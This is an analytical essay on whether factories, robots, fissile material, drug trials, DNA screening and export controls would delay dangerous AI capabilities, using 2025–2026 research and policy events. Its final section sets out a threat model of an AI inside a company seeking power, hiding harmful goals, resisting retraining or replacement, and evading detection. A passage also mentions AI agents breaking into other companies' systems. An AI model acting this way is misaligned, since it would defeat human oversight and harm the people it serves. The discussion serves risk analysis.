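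Weapons also need fuel and people to operate them. Germany built more aircraft in 1944 than in any other year of the war, but it lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use them all. AI would help much more with a shortage of pilots than with a shortage of fuel, because an army could copy a good AI pilot into every suitable drone it owned.

Simple weapons take less time. Ukraine made few drones when Russia invaded in 2022, but by 2024 it was making more than a million a year, mostly small ones built from commercial parts. The delay for a new weapon depends heavily on whether existing factories and suppliers can make most of it.

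### Fissile material

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a bottleneck that knowledge can't remove. The basic principles have been public since 1945, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to make. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent more than four-fifths of its roughly $2 billion on plants to produce these materials and about 4 percent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

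Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until August 1949. It first had to find enough uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, and the reactor started up only in June 1948. An AI that knew everything about bombs would have added little to the spies' description of the design. It might have helped the Soviet Union build the necessary plants sooner, but the country would still have needed them.

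Governments also watch fissile material closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in most countries, and intelligence agencies look for secret ones. A terrorist group without the material could therefore be delayed indefinitely, however good its AI was, unless it stole some. The nine countries that already have nuclear weapons don't face this delay. The bottleneck would weaken for everyone if AI found a cheaper or more easily hidden way to produce the material.

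Few other weapons depend on an ingredient this rare. Drones use much the same motors, batteries and chips as consumer goods, so governments can't control them by guarding a small number of plants.

### From better technology to more factories

Ford's delays came from an economy in which people did the work. Researchers at Forethought expect AI to change that in stages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an intelligence explosion, then a *technology explosion*, in which AI greatly speeds up research in other fields, and then an *industrial explosion*, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories.

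According to the paper, the technology explosion would more likely than not fit a century of progress into a decade. In its model, this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, doubling roughly once a year. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, which would produce more than three hundred years of progress.

These figures count only thinking. The paper also models equipment and physical labour, assuming that they make up 30 percent of research effort and that more thinking can always compensate for a shortage of them. Making progress ten times faster takes about 22 times as much thinking in the simpler model and about 80 times as much in this one, which AI could easily supply.

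The result assumes that more thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment. Suppose thinking and equipment instead depend on each other as strongly as research tasks typically do in Jones's data (a θ of −1). With the same 30 percent share, even unlimited thinking would speed up progress only about 2.5-fold until somebody built more equipment. The paper replies that AI would choose far better experiments, replace some with simulations, and direct people and money towards running more experiments. It also accepts that technological progress might not take off for a few years.

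The paper also points out that mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could produce much of the century's progress even if some fields made none. A military planner waiting for a new engine or lighter armour would gain little from this progress.

### How fast robots could multiply

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to take off later and more slowly than AI itself. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as training ends, but it would need years to build millions of copies of a perfect robot.

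They divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces and reorganises whole factories. Better workers, better management and a shift of office staff into manual jobs might raise output about tenfold, though only once. In the second, robots replace the human workers, so the workforce can grow without waiting for more people. In the third, tiny machines might build things far faster than ordinary factories.

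Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long a robot workforce would initially take to double with today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it. In one method, they calculate how long factories take to produce their own value. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to produce $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less. The calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, and these tend to need more capital per dollar of output.

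Their other method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and does the work of six labourers who each earn $40,000 a year would do so in about five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks, which would be enormously expensive, if possible at all. After adjusting for this and for cheaper labour, they again estimate about a year.

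They call their work a rough research note. Its main text suggests a first doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy example in which automated factories double every two and a half years.

The length of the first doubling matters more as growth speeds up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot workforce, because manufacturers get better with practice. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three. If the first doubling of the workforce takes a year, there will be 8 times as many robots after three years and 64 times as many after four and a half. If the first doubling takes three years, there will be 8 times as many after nine years and 64 times as many after thirteen and a half.

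They suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that such speeds are possible, but not that factories could reach them soon. They also guess that shortages of raw materials won't stop growth, because economies have always found substitutes. That argument is stronger for a whole economy than for a single weapon, as the history of fissile material shows.

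### Wartime factories and today's robots

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* points out that production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities jumped overnight. The Second World War gives some idea of how long, since governments then wanted weapons at almost any price.

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 48,000 in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944. Output grew eightfold in the first two years but only doubled in the next two, although the later aircraft were heavier. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, Daniel Kokotajlo made a rough guess that wartime production of combat aircraft grew tenfold in one or two years and then doubled every year, slightly faster than American output grew.

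In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd calculates how many robots the world's car factories could make if they switched production. They make about 90 million cars a year, each weighing around 1,500 kilograms. If half of that weight went into 80-kilogram robots instead, the factories would make more than 800 million robots a year. He thinks production could reach a billion within five years, or take much longer. Weight is a crude guide, because a robot's hand is much harder to make than a car door.

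The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Shipments in the first half of the year were nearly four times those of a year earlier. If shipments kept quadrupling every year, they would reach a billion a year in about seven years.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. For the same half-year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an even higher estimate.

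Few of these humanoid robots are used in manufacturing. According to Counterpoint's breakdown, reported by Yang (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics. That is about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses in six months. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, mostly machines such as mechanical arms. The total in use rose by only 9 percent, to 5 million.

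AI chips have multiplied faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.35-fold a year, so higher spending must account for the remaining factor of about 1.7.

| What grew | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot shipments, first half of 2026 | Nearly 4-fold | About 6 months |
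| American military aircraft production, 1940–42 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| American military aircraft production, 1942–44 | 1.4-fold | 2 years |
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 1.09-fold | 8 years |

The fastest growth in the table started from a very small base or drew on existing factories. Robot makers could keep up such a pace for several years by taking over car plants and their suppliers. After that they would have to build new plants, and growth would depend on how quickly robots could build them.

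### Could AI do without people?

AI would also need these factories and robots to survive without humans. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone at which an AI population could maintain itself and grow indefinitely if every person died. It would have to run power plants, mine quartz, make chips, and build and repair the robots that did this work. An AI that wanted to exist for long would have a strong reason not to kill everybody before then, because it would still need people to keep it running.

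Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of fifty years, with a less than 10 percent chance that it happens within twenty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never does.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that it is mainly their intelligence, which AI research could improve quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are far from good enough, especially their hands, and that reliability is an even bigger problem. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week would be useless in most jobs, while a human body can work for decades. He recalls visiting a company whose delivery robots already worked well and expecting to see them everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but that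 still hadn't happened.

A lack of practical knowledge could also cause delays. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that chip factories are profitable enough for companies to train AI on this work in advance, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

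Partial independence from human workers may matter before full independence is possible. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce enough people or find enough willing helpers. Lee doubts the number could fall that far, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world. But an AI might not need new chips immediately. If existing chips lasted for many years, a small population of AIs could run on them while building up an industry.

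AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but not to seize power. An AI could control a country while people still ran its power stations. Cotra also describes a later stage, in which every country relies on a fully automated military and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

### Would a lead of months be decisive?

In Cotra's example of a fast takeoff, a six-month lead in AI is enough for a country to dominate its rivals. But that lead only gives the country the knowledge to build more advanced weapons, and it would still have to manufacture them.

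AI could give an army some advantages before any new factories were built. It could search satellite images for hidden launchers, plan supplies, coordinate drones the army already owns, and improve cyber operations. These gains could be large, and many could come through software updates. The army's missile stocks would still limit them, and older equipment might need new parts before AI could control it.

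Other advantages need new hardware. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would have to be confident of destroying almost all of the rival's missiles before launch or intercepting them afterwards. That would probably take large numbers of new sensors and interceptors, all of which must work the first time. AI might find some submarines by analysing existing sonar data better, but a country that missed one submarine could lose several cities.

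A six-month lead in production gives a larger advantage when production grows faster. Suppose two countries start with the same number of robots and grow at the same rate, but one begins six months earlier. The leader will always have about 1.4 times as many robots as its rival if robots double every year, and 64 times as many if they double every month. Davidson and Hadshar's first stage of robot growth is much closer to yearly doubling than monthly.

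The country that leads in AI may also start behind in industry. Tao and Zhang report an estimate that China supplied 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry.

For four years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear bombs, yet the Soviet Union kept control of eastern Europe and built its own bomb. One reason was that production lagged behind the technology. Two years after Hiroshima, the United States had no more than a few dozen bombs. American leaders also had political and moral reasons for restraint, which another government might not share.

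A country that needed several years to build its new arsenal would have trouble hiding the factories. Its rivals could use that time to copy the technology or negotiate, but they might also attack before the weapons were ready.

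## Do laws and regulators slow dangerous uses?

Most laws slow only the people who obey them, but a few control something that even a criminal needs, such as the material for a nuclear bomb. A law's effect on the interval therefore depends on who has to wait, for how long, and who can evade the law.

### Medicines and AI doctors

In the United States, a new drug usually spends six to eight years in human trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then takes about a year to decide whether to approve it.

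Governments can shorten their own part of the process in an emergency. Pfizer began the main trial of its COVID-19 vaccine in late July 2020 and applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November, and the FDA granted it three weeks later. Most of the time went into waiting for enough of the roughly 43,000 volunteers to catch the disease in everyday life. The length of that wait depended partly on biology and partly on a decision about what risks volunteers may take. Researchers could have learned sooner whether the vaccine worked by infecting volunteers on purpose, but Britain didn't approve the first such COVID-19 trial until February 2021.

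Utah is relaxing a different medical rule, which allows only licensed people to prescribe. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can waive a rule for one company and one product for up to a year, with at most two one-year extensions. The profession's regulator must agree each time.

The first such prescribing pilot began in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. About three months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total before its system could send any to a pharmacist without this check, but the office now requires 250 in each group of medicines.

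Even this was too fast for some doctors. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wanted the pilot halted. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

In the autumn of 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from the company Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions, but only for creams and similar treatments for milder acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

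The Utah office says its pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and it demands more evidence where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. This is sensible for patients, but it means the most important uses come last. For instance, the pilots exclude emergency care, where hospitals would most need help in an epidemic. By the time the office allows AI there, the model in the first trial may be several generations old.

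### Screening orders for DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can *screen* each order by comparing the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. Screening can stop even an attacker who ignores the law, unless they can get the DNA another way.

Screening in the United States is largely voluntary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that many leading American firms already do what a new bill would require. These firms cover much of the market, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

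The U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would make screening compulsory for anyone who sells synthetic DNA to buyers in the United States, and for sellers of the benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own. Companies would have to share information, while protecting customers' privacy, so that they could spot anyone splitting a dangerous order among several sellers. Auditors would test companies at random by posing as attackers. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

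Some people would still get round the checks. The bill doesn't cover a foreign company selling to a foreign customer, and a government can make its own DNA. Customer checks also do little to stop a scientist with a respectable job and bad intentions. A list of known dangerous sequences may miss a new one designed by AI, so the bill directs the government to research software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence would do.

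The bill would also take effect slowly, because officials would have a year after it became law to write the rules. Senators introduced it on 29 January 2026, according to FYI's page on the bill (2026), so even if it had become law that day, the rules would not have been due until January 2027. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive later in 2027. The bill would require officials to update the rules at least every two years, which is frequent for a regulation but could be slow for a field where AI does much of the research.

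### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its more than 180 member countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors to check that they comply.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. It built the anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk after the treaty came into force. Member countries spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. Inspection is difficult partly because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is large and has few other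 uses.

The ban probably still causes some delay, because a government that breaks it has to hide the work. Secrecy slowed past programmes by keeping their scientists from learning from one another. But AI could shorten this delay if a small, isolated team could use a model running on its own computers to get much of the advice it would otherwise need from other experts.

### Nineteen days in June

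Governments can act much faster when they restrict the AI itself. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone's access to both models.

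*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute behind the letter. Another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the result was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known and that rival models could also find.

The government could move so quickly because export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, without consulting the public. A senior official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision either (S&P Global, 2026). The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had consistently held that using software remotely is not an export, and that one of Anthropic's customers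 sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The government then lifted the controls. The company had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The order had much less effect inside Anthropic. It barred the company's foreign employees from using the models, and the second letter exempted them only for Mythos 5. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But the order as Anthropic and Mayer Brown describe it did not apply to American staff, and Anthropic wrote in its statement of disabling the models for customers. As described, the order would not have stopped the company from using AI to develop the next model.

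A block on release could thus delay everyone outside a company, including attackers, while research automation continued inside it. When the block ended, the public might get a more capable system than the one the government had worried about. The government would also have to act before anyone published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of the weights once they are public.

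The episode affected other companies too. Another developer launched its next models on 26 June but, at the government's request, released them only to a small group at first. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's supposedly voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models has in effect become a licensing system. As of October, the government had not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

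### Does the law slow defenders more than attackers?

Attackers can ignore the laws that hospitals, vaccine makers and water companies have to follow. If AI speeds up both sides' work, legal delays could cause defenders who were ahead to fall behind.

Suppose an attacker needs four years of work to make a weapon. A vaccine against it needs one year of work, followed by two years of trials and approval. If both sides start today, the vaccine is ready a year before the weapon. Now suppose AI makes all the work four times as fast but leaves the trials and approval unchanged. The attacker finishes after one year, while the vaccine takes two years and three months.

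The law causes only part of that deficit. If official approval takes three months of the two years and the rest is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond, abolishing the approval process would still leave the vaccine a year behind the weapon. Governments can also waive many rules once people start dying, as they did in 2020. The argument that law slows defense is stronger for preparations made in ordinary times, when no emergency justifies an exception. For example, a hospital that wants AI to run part of its network may have to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own lawyers before it can test the system.

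The June order shows how a rule aimed at attackers can also restrict defenders. Organisations that protect critical infrastructure could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks. Would-be attackers lost access to the same models, but if Anthropic was right about its rivals, both sides could do some of the same work with other AI.

Other rules help defenders. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a US programme that lets the government see new models up to thirty days before release. Defenders can use that time to find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same tools. Fist and colleagues doubt that this would work as well in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software. They call a field "offense-dominant" if defences can't arrive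 in time, and warn that faster AI research would leave even less time to prepare them.

Attackers also depend on people who obey the law. A terrorist may ignore every regulation on biology, but the company that sells him DNA or rents him a robotic laboratory has premises, employees and a bank account, so courts can enforce the law against it. A country that wants to train its own powerful AI needs chips that few companies can make. Fist and colleagues recommend tighter controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, and want the government to track where American chips go.

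These controls work best when there are few suppliers, no good substitutes, and dangerous orders are easy to tell from innocent ones. Nuclear material meets all three conditions fairly well. Synthetic DNA meets them less well, because it has more suppliers and benchtop machines could replace some of those suppliers. Chip controls can slow a rival government that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but they hardly affect a criminal who runs a published model on a few owned or rented machines.

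### When a rule starts to cost something

A safety rule is easy to support while it has little effect, but pressure to loosen it grows once it makes a company lose customers or a country lose its lead. Voluntary DNA screening has this problem because a company that checks every order has to pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't. Making screening compulsory removes that disadvantage among domestic companies, though foreign competitors may still gain.

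Governments compete in the same way. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind its predecessor's export rule for advanced AI because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Thirteen months later the same administration imposed a far broader restriction on two models, then lifted it within three weeks. Rozenshtein wrote during the ban that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Competition was a strong reason not to let the ban last, but it may not be why the ban ended, since the two sides may also have settled their technical disagreement.

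Competition doesn't always prevent regulation. An article in Lawfare disputes the common claim that China is racing ahead on AI without rules. Every AI service for the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment before launch, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. A country can evidently review models before release and still have a strong AI industry. But like the American order, China's requirement applies to what companies offer the public, so it is weak evidence that a government would accept limits on the research itself. Limits on research would put a country at a much greater disadvantage if a rival didn't adopt them too.

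### A delay made on purpose

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues found the request too vague to judge, so they turned it into a conditional plan. The government would work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff out of that research. The company could use them instead to spread the benefits of existing AI, or to make AI safer and society better able to withstand it.

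The plan would lengthen the research span and give defenders more resources during it. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress depends on research labour and experiment compute, a company that moved half of both elsewhere would halve its pace. If it would otherwise have taken six months to get from automated research to broadly superhuman AI, it would take a year. Research that had been running at ten times its old speed would still run at five times. Fist and colleagues also argue that paced research could improve AI much faster than it improves today.

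Fist and colleagues want any policy adopted now to be worthwhile even if the danger never arises, and to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. The second condition is harder to meet. If only American companies slowed down, foreign ones would catch up, and if only the leading company crossed the threshold, it alone would have to slow down. They therefore recommend research into ways for countries to verify what each other's data centres are doing, and talks with China on managing rapid progress. Until such verification methods exist, each government would have to rely largely on its intelligence agencies to find out whether the other was complying with an agreement.

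The plan leaves open which activities the thresholds should cover and how long officials would have to decide if progress were exponential. Setting a threshold also requires measurements, such as how much research AI does unsupervised and how quickly models are improving. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish these figures but advise against requiring it by law, reserving legal requirements for matters such as safety plans and incidents. Voluntary publication avoids a heavy burden on companies, but a company nearing a threshold would have the strongest reason to stop publishing.

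Current law does little to help officials learn of dangerous AI systems. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's nor New York's law on advanced AI would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into other companies' systems in July. In June, the Commerce Department was able to act within hours because Anthropic had already released its model and another company had tested it. Officials would not learn of the dangers of a system that had never left the laboratory unless its developer, or someone working there, chose to tell them.

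## Can highly capable AI get round the remaining bottlenecks?

A research step may be slow only because of how people do it today. A more capable AI might need fewer experiments, replace some with simulations, run more at once, or reach the same goal without them. Most estimates of how long a bottleneck will last start from how long the work takes people today, so they would be a poor guide to the delays AI will face if it can work in these ways.

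Eight three-month experiments take two years if each depends on the one before. An AI that learned twice as much from each experiment would need only four and finish in a year. If it could also reliably simulate two of those four, it would finish in six months.

An AI could also start follow-up experiments before it has the first result. If an experiment has three possible results, a laboratory can start all three follow-ups at the same time as the first experiment and later ignore two of them. This saves three months but takes four experiments instead of two. The number of experiments rises quickly with each extra round, and running four rounds at once would take 40 experiments instead of four.

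A clever enough researcher may find that some of a field's tasks are unnecessary. Jones's formula for the maximum speedup from partial automation doesn't account for this, because it is based on a fixed list of tasks.

### Davidson's answer to the vaccine example

Davidson defended this view in a discussion of *The costs of caution*, an essay about what people would lose if the world slowed AI down. In the essay's scenario, hundreds of millions of superhuman AI researchers work on medicine. A reader objected that the COVID-19 vaccine was quick to design but slow to test, make and distribute.

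Davidson replied that AGI could still bring cures much sooner. If people would otherwise have cured cancer in 2200 and AGI arrives in 2035, the cure might come in 2040. This is a good answer to doubts that AI will transform medicine. But his example still has a five-year delay after AGI, which is a long time for anyone preparing for a dangerous capability.

He also thought AI could shorten the delay. It might find ways to verify drugs so reliably that human trials become unnecessary. Regulators could then change their rules, or patients could buy the drugs in countries that already allowed it. For manufacturing, he imagined 100 million of the most competent people working remotely on the COVID-19 vaccine. They could plan the best use of every American factory and transport route, instruct workers in real time, and recruit and train more. More speculatively, AGI might soon design robots to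 do the physical work.

Better planning could help immediately because it needs no scientific breakthrough, but only until the existing equipment was running at full capacity. Replacing drug trials could save more time, but people would need a reason to trust the replacement. The most obvious way to earn that trust is to predict the results of many trials correctly before they finish, so the first drugs would still have to wait for trial results.

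### What AlphaFold replaced

Prediction has already replaced one slow experiment on a large scale. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that determining the shape of a single protein in a laboratory can take months or years and costs roughly $100,000 to $300,000. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins from AlphaFold2, and by 2022 its database held more than 200 million. Determining that many in laboratories would have cost $20 trillion at $100,000 each. A forecast of the supply of protein structures based on the number of laboratories would have been far too low.

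AlphaFold2 could do this because it learned from earlier experiments. Laboratories had been adding structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971. The review article *The rapid developments of membrane protein structure biology* describes the breakthrough as the culmination of decades of effort.

Deep learning has had less success with RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, than with proteins, and the archive contains relatively few RNA structures to learn from. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports on the 2024 round of CASP, a contest in predicting molecular structures, which included 42 RNA and related targets. When a target had no similar structure in the archive, almost all the predictions were poor, and the best deep-learning systems did no better than traditional methods. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need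 of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* concludes that RNA structure prediction still seems to be in a "pre-AlphaFold era". RNA may also be harder to predict for other reasons, and the systems in the contest are now two years old. But in 2024, the methods that had worked so well for proteins did not make up for the shortage of RNA data.

Even for proteins, laboratories still run experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which they determine structures has hardly changed. Researchers often use a prediction as a starting point for interpreting their measurements. In a summary of the study, NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that by the end of 2024 they were doing so for more than half of the new structures of proteins with no close relative in the archive.

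Mohnen and Gans found that AlphaFold2 increased the number of experimental structures by 41 percent for proteins that it predicts well. The two results are compatible because they compared well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, and laboratories can shift attention between the two groups without doing more work in total. Much of the extra work examined how proteins change shape or bind to other molecules, which AlphaFold2's predictions don't show. The number of proteins whose structure laboratories determined for the first time did not rise.

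By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) cites an analysis in which scientists who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40 percent more novel structures, and these were more likely to differ from known ones. But scientists who adopt a new tool early may be unusually productive or adventurous anyway.

Experiments can continue even after the original delay is gone. Scientists who no longer have to spend a year finding a protein's basic shape can spend that year on a harder question. Someone who needs only the basic shape saves the whole year.

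AlphaFold2 also moved the bottleneck in drug development without removing it. After its release, research on proteins that had lacked a known structure grew by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on other proteins, and by more than 35 percent by 2024. Hill and Stein found no matching shift in early drug development. They suggest that biologists must establish which of these proteins matter in disease before companies will invest in drugs that target them.

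### Why new drugs still need trials

AI has made the early stages of drug development faster. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that uses AI to design drugs, says it finds a candidate ready for final laboratory and animal tests in 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

One of the company's drugs, rentosertib, is now in a phase 3 trial, the last and largest kind before approval. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 people with a lung-scarring disease. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), the first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the main results should arrive in October 2029. This trial alone should therefore take about three years, while by the company's figures AI typically saves it one to three years at the start of a project.

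Each patient takes the drug for only one of those three years. Finding enough suitable patients probably takes up much of the other two, and AI could speed that up. AI can't make a year of treatment pass faster, but it might find an early sign that predicts how patients will be doing at the end. In the 1990s, the FDA began approving HIV drugs based on how much virus remained in patients' blood, instead of waiting to see who became ill or died. It could do so because earlier trials had shown that the amount of virus predicted what happened to patients later.

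As of November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA expects to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That would be nearly seven years after researchers identified the compound in 2020. AI's share of the credit is also disputed. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research doesn't like the label "first AI-approved drug".

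AI could also help by choosing better drugs to test. About 70 percent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 percent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass phase 3, so only 6 or 7 percent pass all three. If AI could pick out the successful ones in advance, companies would get about fifteen times as many useful drugs from the same number tested. But each drug would still spend years in trials.

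AI is not close to choosing that well yet. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage may not last. For example, an AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS failed to get beyond an early trial.

### When prediction can replace an experiment

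AlphaFold2 had many solved protein structures to learn from, and a protein's basic shape depends mostly on its sequence of amino acids. Whether a drug helps depends on the patient's whole body over months or years, and far fewer completed trials are available to learn from. Prediction works best when people have already studied many similar cases and the answer depends on things they have measured.

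A shortage of data need not last. The protein archive took fifty years to build partly because scientists determined each structure for their own purposes. An AI with access to automated laboratories could choose experiments to fill the gaps, and might also learn more from each one, but this would still take time. Meanwhile, Mohnen and Gans found that laboratories have produced fewer structures from unfamiliar protein families since AlphaFold2 appeared, so the next generation of AI may have less data where it needs it most. A lack of data is a bigger obstacle to developing a new kind of weapon than to copying an existing one.

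The reliability a user needs also matters. A chemist can act on a prediction that is right half the time if checking it takes an afternoon. A regulator needs far stronger evidence before letting millions of people take a drug. Attackers who don't care about harming themselves or bystanders may accept predictions that no regulator would.

Prediction cannot replace a step whose purpose is to make something. A perfect simulation of a uranium enrichment plant produces no enriched uranium. To save time on such a step, AI has to find a faster way to make the material or a plan that doesn't need it.

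### Could AI take control without new technology?

An AI system might not need new weapons to gain power. People who seize power rarely invent anything. Generals who stage a coup, for example, use the existing army, and succeed if enough officers obey and nobody stops them in time. An AI inside an AI company could likewise seek influence through computers, money and people. Automating the economy would require millions of organisations to adopt AI, while an AI seeking power might need only one to start with. It could therefore try to take control while people still did most of the world's work.

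In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) explains why a company might not anticipate this. He estimates that 10,000 AI researchers would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time readers could get through about a ten-thousandth of that, so they would have to rely on other AI systems to summarise it. Lermen also expects safety research to fall behind. If a vastly superhuman system turned out to have harmful goals, it might hide them and stop the company from retraining or replacing it.

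This argument doesn't depend on robots, factories or new weapons, so shortages of them would not delay the danger, but slow AI research would. Lermen's simple model of rapid progress assumes that AI overcomes slow experiments and shortages of data and chips. If it didn't, people would have longer to study each system before building a more capable one.

An AI's attempt to gain power would also meet obstacles. Banks and cloud companies keep records, and people can refuse to help, make mistakes or report what they have seen. If a plan had ten steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, the whole plan would have about a 35 percent chance of going unnoticed. A more capable AI would improve those odds and look for a plan with fewer steps.

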